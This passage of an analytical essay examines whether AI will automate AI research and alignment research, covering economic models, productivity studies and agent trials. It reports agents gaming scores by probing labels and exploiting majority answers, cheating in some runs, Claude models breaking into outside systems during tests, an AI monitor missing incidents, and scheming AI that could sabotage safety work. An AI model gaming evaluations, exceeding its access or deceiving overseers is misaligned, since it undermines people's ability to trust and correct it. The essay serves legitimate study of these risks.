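Here r is the output at a task, and θ, which is negative, determines how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest. Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1. Jones and a co-author had earlier estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the median was about −1. Those estimates come from differences between the people in research teams, so they may not apply to machines.

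Jones's limit on how much progress speeds up is 225-fold, not tenfold, if AI becomes infinitely good at its tasks and takes over 90 per cent of what people do now. Under Amdahl's law, the people whose tasks AI takes over aren't reassigned, but Jones assumes that the laboratory moves its whole budget to the remaining tenth of people's tasks. Ten times as many people then work on those tasks, which raises the limit from 10 to 100. AI also perfects the tasks that machines already did, which take up a third of the budget at the start, and this raises the limit to 225 (100 × 1.5²). If AI takes over only a quarter of people's tasks, the limit is fourfold.

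The lower limit is more realistic for work where extra people don't help. A lab with ten times as many engineers could probably review ten times as much code, but adding research directors would not improve its choice of direction to the same degree.

Jones's equations also show how much of a research budget goes to people. With θ = −1, their share is

1/(1 + γ/((1 − γ)√C))

where γ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and C is how many times more work a dollar buys from a machine than from a person. Jones's usual starting point, with half the tasks automated and a third of the budget spent on machines, implies C = 4.

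| Share of tasks machines can do | People's share of the budget, C = 4 | People's share of the budget, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 95% | 10% | 34% |
| 99% | 2% | 9% |

When machines improve at the tasks they already do, the laboratory spends less on those tasks and more on people, but when machines take over more tasks, people's share of spending falls. A laboratory that went from the top left of the table to the bottom right would need about seven times its old budget to pay its researchers the same total. Better AI can therefore be good or bad for researchers, depending on whether it mainly improves at tasks that are already automated or takes over new ones.

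Jones expects large differences between fields. A superhuman AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, similarly notes that software developers can test almost everything on a computer, so AI can repeat the cycle of designing and testing thousands of times. AI research has this advantage too, but many of its tests involve training a model, which takes a lot of compute.

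### Can research labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimates of σ for compute and labour at leading AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations in all. They assumed that each company divides its spending between compute and staff in the cheapest way, which gives

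ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + company effect

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is their pay and r is the price of compute. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that when the price of compute halves relative to pay, companies use about six times as much compute per employee (2^2.58 ≈ 6.0). If this estimate is right, compute and labour would be easy to substitute for each other.

But a bigger model takes more compute to test. An experiment that was realistic for a model of 2019 may reveal little about one of 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. This adds T, the compute used for training those models, to the equation:

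ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + company effect

The estimate of σ was now −0.10. In the theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no amount of extra labour can make up for missing experiments.

The two estimates differ because computing got cheaper while full-scale experiments got more expensive. Companies responded to cheaper computing by using much more of it per employee, as we would expect if computing and employees were substitutes. But the cost of a full-scale experiment rose faster than pay because models grew so quickly. Companies could have replaced some of these experiments with more careful work by researchers, but the share of their spending that went to pay fell instead.

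The data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the lower estimate, because if research compute is a fixed share of training compute, the number of full-scale experiments never changes and the equation largely uses training compute to explain training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, since Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, later estimated that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

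The higher estimate isn't secure either. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of all their checks as similar, but 0.89 would indicate complements rather than substitutes. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and much of the pay data comes from job postings and salary websites.

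The value of σ determines whether AI could improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve each year in proportion to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of existing algorithms and F is research effort. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort. In the example with σ = 0.5, output could never exceed 2, however many AI researchers the company ran. Explosive growth would then require φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, and it would mean that human researchers could have produced explosive growth without any AI.

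Researchers can partly get around the ceiling with small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a company can try a thousand ideas with the resources one full-scale test would take. People already do this, so small experiments would change the outlook only if AI became better than people at predicting full-scale results from them.

### When would AI research speed itself up?

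Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or chips. More capable AI would have to improve algorithms enough to produce another, larger improvement in AI. In simplified form, their condition is

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

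The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many tests of AI into one scale. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are estimated to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. When efficiency rises 2.7-fold, capability rises by about 6.5 points on the index. The condition is therefore met if one extra point of capability raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

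For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. If switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made research 15 per cent more productive, AI progress at Anthropic would sustain its own acceleration.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). An average of 15 per cent would have made research more than nine times as productive.

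Cunningham and colleagues think that 9 per cent is probably too high, because the staff were judging their own productivity and AI helps with only some of the work. The threshold of 15 per cent is also uncertain. They based it on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They also cite a 2026 estimate of a tenfold yearly gain, which covers the whole process of making a model, not just the first stage of training. With this figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, which is below 9. But research effort has recently grown faster as companies have begun to run many AI agents, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for ruling out an acceleration.

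According to Cunningham and colleagues, the deciding factor is how much research effort a more capable model adds. This amount has probably been rising, but there is almost no direct evidence about it. They ask AI companies to publish what share of technical advances AI produces and how much the companies spend on people, experiments and running AI for research.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose that a training process has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, the process would still need half as much compute as before, so its efficiency could at most double. AI is likely to help most with work whose results take little compute to check, such as making existing code run faster, and least with work such as designing a new kind of model, where a proper test takes a lot of compute.

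None of this determines what happens to researchers' jobs. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements as good as people's at the same cost, but they point out that companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. AI could also replace every researcher without accelerating progress, if good ideas became harder to find.

### What happens inside AI companies

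In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The researchers chose at random whether the developers could use AI for each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

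The trial used tools from early 2025 that are now out of date, so it no longer shows how useful AI is. It is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. METR later tried to repeat the experiment, but some developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and the tasks they held back were probably the ones where AI would have helped most. In METR's survey of May 2026, technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the estimate from Anthropic's staff.

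Other measures have also risen steeply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code from a chatbot to using agents that write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an agent can write many lines that a person would not have needed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company clearly finds this use worth the money, but it didn't publish the starting share, which may have been tiny.

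A more relevant test is whether AI can make the decisions that researchers make. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions with those of researchers, Claude models from 2025 made the better decision about half of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. The comparison covered individual choices about what to do next, which is often described as the part of research that will stay human, but not the direction of a research programme.

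Google DeepMind is more cautious. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, although some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work rose from 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. About 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

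If the last two figures cover the same changes, at least 79 per cent of them were mostly AI's work and still needed a person. This is the kind of partial automation that Gans and Goldfarb describe. But the 88 per cent is a share of changes, not hours, so a change that needs two short instructions counts the same as one that an engineer half rewrites. We therefore cannot use the figure in Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster the work could go.

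In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases. This can be true even though it seems to conflict with the October report, because AI can contribute a lot to each model without making progress faster, especially if other sources of progress are getting harder to exploit. The report is stronger evidence than the interview because the lab based it on measurements. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

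Tests of AI on research problems give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but have low pass rates on complex debugging problems. They also cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra, who found weaknesses in both AI's research judgement and its execution. Test problems differ from those that come up in training a real model, so these results don't directly show how much AI contributes inside a company.

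### Full automation soon, or lasting bottlenecks?

Experts interpret this evidence very differently. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., January 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that some observers see the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software.

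Several company leaders are in the first group. OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a target of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Such expectations help both companies raise money, but the companies also see unreleased models before anyone else.

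The best argument for full automation soon starts with the fact that nearly every step of AI research happens on a computer, so software can reach most of the tasks. Companies can measure many of the results automatically, which helps them train AI to produce better ones. They also gain more from each further step. By Amdahl's law, going from 90 to 99 per cent automation raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times, so companies have a strong reason to focus on whatever their researchers still do. AI's performance on research decisions also improved substantially within about a year.

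Those who expect lasting bottlenecks can point to a long history of machines that became far better than people at part of research. Benjamin Jones observes that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding has not advanced nearly as fast. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test, and that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such bottlenecks. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people still chose the research goals at AI companies. Google DeepMind found in October that people remained involved in its research.

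The historical argument is less convincing for AI than for earlier machines. A computer that inverts matrices never gets better at choosing which matrix to invert, whereas language models have improved both at carrying out tasks and at choosing them. It also matters whether the weak links are in AI research or in the wider economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take these constraints. He discusses a forecast by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, in which AI adds only about 4 per cent to output by 2040. That forecast covers the whole economy, including care homes and building sites, while AI research involves fewer physical tasks.

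The argument from compute is stronger, but it mostly concerns how fast AI research will progress. Some algorithmic improvements only help in larger models, so progress could stall if training runs stopped growing. Chips and power may also run short. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These limits would make a company prefer a human researcher to an equally good AI system only if running the AI used up scarce chips that the company needed for experiments. People could then keep some of the work, since they would leave those chips free.

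Forecasts that look contradictory may therefore be compatible. In METR's 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute (which combines chips and better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. Clark's 60 per cent is the chance that AI could do the work by itself. Someone who expects AI to replace most researchers while compute limits the pace could consistently accept Clark's figure and either of the survey's.

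### How AI research compares with the historical cases

The six features from the historical cases can be scored for AI research as of late 2026:

| Feature | AI research |
|---|---|
| Unmet demand at a lower price? | yes |
| Remaining task stays with people? | so far |
| Machines improving at it? | yes |
| Output cheap to check? | for faster code, yes; for new research directions, no |
| Law or liability requires a person? | no general requirement |
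| Process could do without it? | unknown |

Rising demand for AI research protects researchers' jobs less than it seems to. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a company tripled its budget and AI reduced the share for salaries to a tenth, total pay for researchers would fall by 10 per cent (3 × 0.1/0.333 = 0.9), and the rest of the budget would go to chips.

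Growth in staff is weak evidence too. Leading AI companies grew their staff two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but the number of telephone operators was also still rising in 1930, when almost a third of AT&T's telephones already had dials. In both cases, the industry's growth could hide the replacement of people at particular tasks.

AI researchers have less protection than radiologists because no law requires their involvement. Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep people overseeing the process, and other companies may do the same for safety. But a few people could oversee thousands of agents, so keeping people in charge would not necessarily preserve many jobs.

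In the features forecasters can observe, AI research looks most like factory weaving, where jobs grew while machines improved. Factory weavers differed from telephone operators in whether the process could eventually do without the task left to people. For AI researchers, that task is mainly deciding what to work on and recognising whether a result is important. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions suggests that AI may take over this task, but people are still involved at Google DeepMind, which suggests that it has not done so yet.

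The answer may also differ within the profession, as it did between human computers and the scientists who assigned their calculations. Engineers who mainly implement and run other people's experiments do work that AI already does well and that companies can check easily. Researchers who choose the experiments are safer for now, and a shortage of compute makes their judgement more valuable as long as they choose better than AI does.

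## Will AI replace the people who do alignment research?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to check that the systems do. They use much the same methods as other AI researchers, but often find it harder to tell whether they have succeeded. They first choose a problem, such as why a model lies under pressure, and a way to measure it. Then they design and run experiments, for example by retraining the model and testing whether it lies less. If it does, they have to work out whether the model has become more honest or has only learned to pass the test. Finally, someone has to judge from the evidence whether a system is safe to deploy.

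AI agents can already design and run many of the experiments. Whether people keep their jobs in this field depends mostly on the other three tasks.

### A plan to hand over the work

Many alignment researchers want AI to take over their work, which was probably true of few weavers or telephone operators. In 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, suggested that people might be unable to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, and could instead aim to build a first AI system aligned well enough to help them align more capable ones.

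A year later OpenAI turned this idea into a programme. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company. The team planned to build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, about three years before its mid-2027 deadline.

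The plan continued after the team ended. Leike went to Anthropic, which said in August 2026 that it wants to automate safety research so that the research keeps pace with the rest of AI.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical version of the plan. In this version, developers first build agents that can do experimental work and confirm that they are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). These agents help gather evidence about the next generation of AI, which does the same for its successor, and people delegate more of the research each time. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand over the main responsibility.

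In the early stages, people still set the targets and draw the conclusions. Later they act more like a funding body, which chooses what research to fund and evaluates the results. A funding body employs far fewer people than work on the research it funds, so if the plan succeeds, most of today's jobs in alignment research will probably disappear.

### Why advocates expect it to work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the main reason to try is that human researchers are slow and scarce. They could fall far behind if AI speeds up the rest of AI research.

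A second argument is that checking research takes less effort than producing it, so a few people could supervise a great deal of work by machines. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research.

The argument works only if people can recognise good research. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance but could fail in many ways, for instance because people misjudge the results or because the AI is scheming. He hopes that automated experiments, which are easier to judge, will help researchers learn how to supervise AI on more theoretical questions.

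### What the agents achieved

Two trials at Anthropic have compared agents with human alignment researchers. The first, published in April 2026 by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A weak model labels examples, such as which of two chat replies is better, and makes mistakes. The task is to train a stronger model from these labels without seeing the right answers. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

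PGR = (P − W)/(S − W)

P is the trained model's accuracy, W is the weak model's accuracy, and S is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. If W is 60 per cent and S is 80 per cent, a method that reaches 75 per cent scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they invented new methods and worked about seven times as many hours as two people would in seven eight-hour days, but each of those hours cost only about $22.

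Their results only partly carried over to other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, though they suspect that they didn't apply it well.

The agents also found ways to score without solving the problem. On the mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. Some changed their answer to a single question and watched the score to learn the right label. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

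*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the second trial, which covered ten known failures, including deception, invented facts and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tried them on small models, and the methods were scored on three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark is the share the method closes of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score is the geometric mean of these, so a method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero overall.

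For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, which the team then tested. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the researchers closed 20 per cent. For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved on the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

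However, the researchers had only one attempt and did not see any results. On three of the seven failures, none of their ideas scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. An idea can score zero by failing a single benchmark, and its author might have fixed that failure after seeing the result.

The agents also had about 150 attempts at each failure, while the people had roughly four. If all the methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best of 150 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.0. That kind of luck wouldn't carry over to a new benchmark, so the agents' methods do seem to work, but it's uncertain how much better they are than the people's. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison of agents and people.

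The difference in cost is easier to establish. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one person working for eight. Excluding the cost of chips, a company could get about 150 tested methods from agents for less than it would pay a person to come up with one idea and not test it.

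### Which work the trials left to people

The agents might still need people to point them in the right direction. In the April trial, agents did much better when each started from a different broad direction. In August, starting from a researcher's specific idea didn't help. Both results could hold, because a broad direction mainly keeps the agents from all trying the same thing. But the results give little support to the view that agents need experienced people to choose their experiments.

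People did choose the ten failures and the benchmarks in the August trial, and this mattered because agents that worked with only one benchmark produced methods that didn't carry over to new tests. Wen and colleagues similarly expect the bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, reaches the same conclusion by separating different kinds of alignment work. Experiments need nearly the same abilities as other AI research, so companies will automate them anyway. Deciding what to measure is closer to theory and harder to automate, because there is no clear sign of progress to train on. A large supply of automated experiments makes deciding what to measure more valuable.

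Neither trial tested the harder problem of aligning systems more capable than people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. An agent that fixes today's measurable failures might not help much with the failures he worries about in future models.

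### What if nobody notices the mistake?

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts can agree whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training agents to please human judges on such tasks would teach the agents to produce research that looks right, and the remaining errors would mostly be ones people overlook. This could happen even if no agent were scheming.

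One such task is combining evidence. Suppose three studies each find that a model is not scheming, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 per cent. But if half of each study's risk comes from a shared assumption, such as that the model cannot recognise a test, the chance is about 5 per cent, and a hundred more studies with the same assumption would not reduce it. Agents that share training data and weights are likely to share assumptions. In the August trial, for example, the program that approved the agents' code ran on the same Claude model as the agents.

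The plan also requires a new judgement for every generation. If each judgement has a 5 per cent chance of approving a misaligned successor, and nobody corrects the error later, the chance of getting ten generations right is about 60 per cent (0.95^10).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an error that initially went unnoticed. Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests that accidentally gave them internet access. To find such cases quickly, the company relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff found only while assembling material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. People could not have read that many transcripts, so this isn't evidence that they would have done better.

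The trials contain evidence for both sides. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, as Leike's argument predicts. But they did not foresee the agents' cheating, and they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, but nobody knows how much they missed.

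Bowkis and colleagues' objection applies mainly to judging whether a system is safe, and much less to the kind of work the trials automated. Chen and colleagues cite them to support starting with failures that benchmarks can measure. The disagreement is about whether success on measurable problems will lead to trustworthy AI judgement on those that benchmarks can't measure, and no trial has tested that yet.

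### What METR's reviewers contributed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through a long series of claims that misalignment in the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe. Two of these claims are that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly and that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report includes Claude's review of the argument, so AI already takes part in assessing this risk.

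METR published its own review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability stops being a reason for confidence as models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

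This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but didn't remove anything.

In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the company's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. A computer program could easily have caught the miscounted answer. It is harder to build a benchmark for noticing that an argument leaves out an important possibility, although language models may be able to notice such omissions too. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on the basis of other evidence.

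Reviewers with much more access also left some questions unsettled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

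Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, so a lot depends on judgement. She therefore wants outside investigators not only to check companies' claims but also to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, which for now means more work for people.

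### Needed, or kept for accountability?

All three METR reviews concluded, as Anthropic had, that the risk was low. They were useful for the reasons and doubts they added, but there are no known correct answers to check these against. That makes it hard to tell whether human reviewers are needed because they see things AI misses, or whether companies keep them because someone has to be accountable for the decision.

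Whether AI replaces alignment researchers depends partly on whether they catch errors that AI misses, not just on how skilled they are. Suppose a company's safety assessments contain 100 serious errors, and AI reviewers catch 90 of them. A person who catches 10 errors, eight of which the AI missed, adds much more than a person who catches 30, only two of which the AI missed.

If Bowkis and colleagues are right that training leaves mostly the errors people overlook, human reviewers will contribute less and less even though errors remain. Their argument is a good reason to worry about automation, but not to expect human reviewers to stay useful.

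A human reviewer with nothing to gain from a release can provide useful accountability even if an AI system is better at finding errors. Cotra points out that outside scientists would be harmed by a loss of control over AI but gain much less than company staff from moving fast, so they may balance safety against speed differently. But this role requires only a few people.

A company could test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in its assessments and recording who finds them. Without such a record, human sign-off on safety decisions is weak evidence that people improve those decisions.

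### How alignment research differs from the historical cases

The features from the historical cases give different answers for different parts of the field:

| Feature | Fixing measurable failures | Choosing measures and judging safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet demand at a lower price? | yes | yes |
| Remaining task stays with people? | increasingly not | so far |
| Machines improving at it? | yes | probably, but hard to measure |
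| Output cheap to check? | mostly | no |
| Law or liability requires a person? | no general requirement | no general requirement |
| Process could do without it? | no, but agents can do it | yes, though perhaps not safely |

Alignment researchers who mainly fix measurable failures are in a similar position to telephone operators in the 1920s. Demand for their work is high, but machines can increasingly meet it.

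Judging safety is more like reading scans, except that the law also protects radiologists from being replaced. The historical cases couldn't show whether radiologists kept their jobs because of the law or because their work is hard to check. Safety judgements are hard to check but have little legal protection, so whether AI takes them over will help show whether being hard to check is enough to protect a job.

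Alignment research is unusual because faster AI progress increases the need for it. If AI cut the human time for each safety assessment by 60 per cent while companies assessed three times as many models, they would need 20 per cent more people for this work (3 × 0.4 = 1.2). But companies may buy less safety research than the public would want, because much of the harm from a misaligned system would fall on people outside the company. They do respond when problems become obvious. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety after a series of incidents.

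Unlike the earlier machines, a scheming AI agent could deliberately produce poor alignment research or approve a successor that shares its hidden aims. This is a reason to have someone else check its work, though the checker could be a different AI system. Scheming isn't needed to explain the cheating in the trials, since agents trained to raise a score may do whatever raises it.

The most important difference may be how a company learns that it has replaced people too early. Klarna found out in little more than a year, because its customer service got worse. A company that hands safety judgements to AI too early might see nothing wrong, because a mistaken assessment can look like a correct one until a model causes serious harm. Alignment researchers could therefore lose their jobs while their judgement is still needed, and a forecaster who predicted the job losses would appear to have been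 right about what AI can do.
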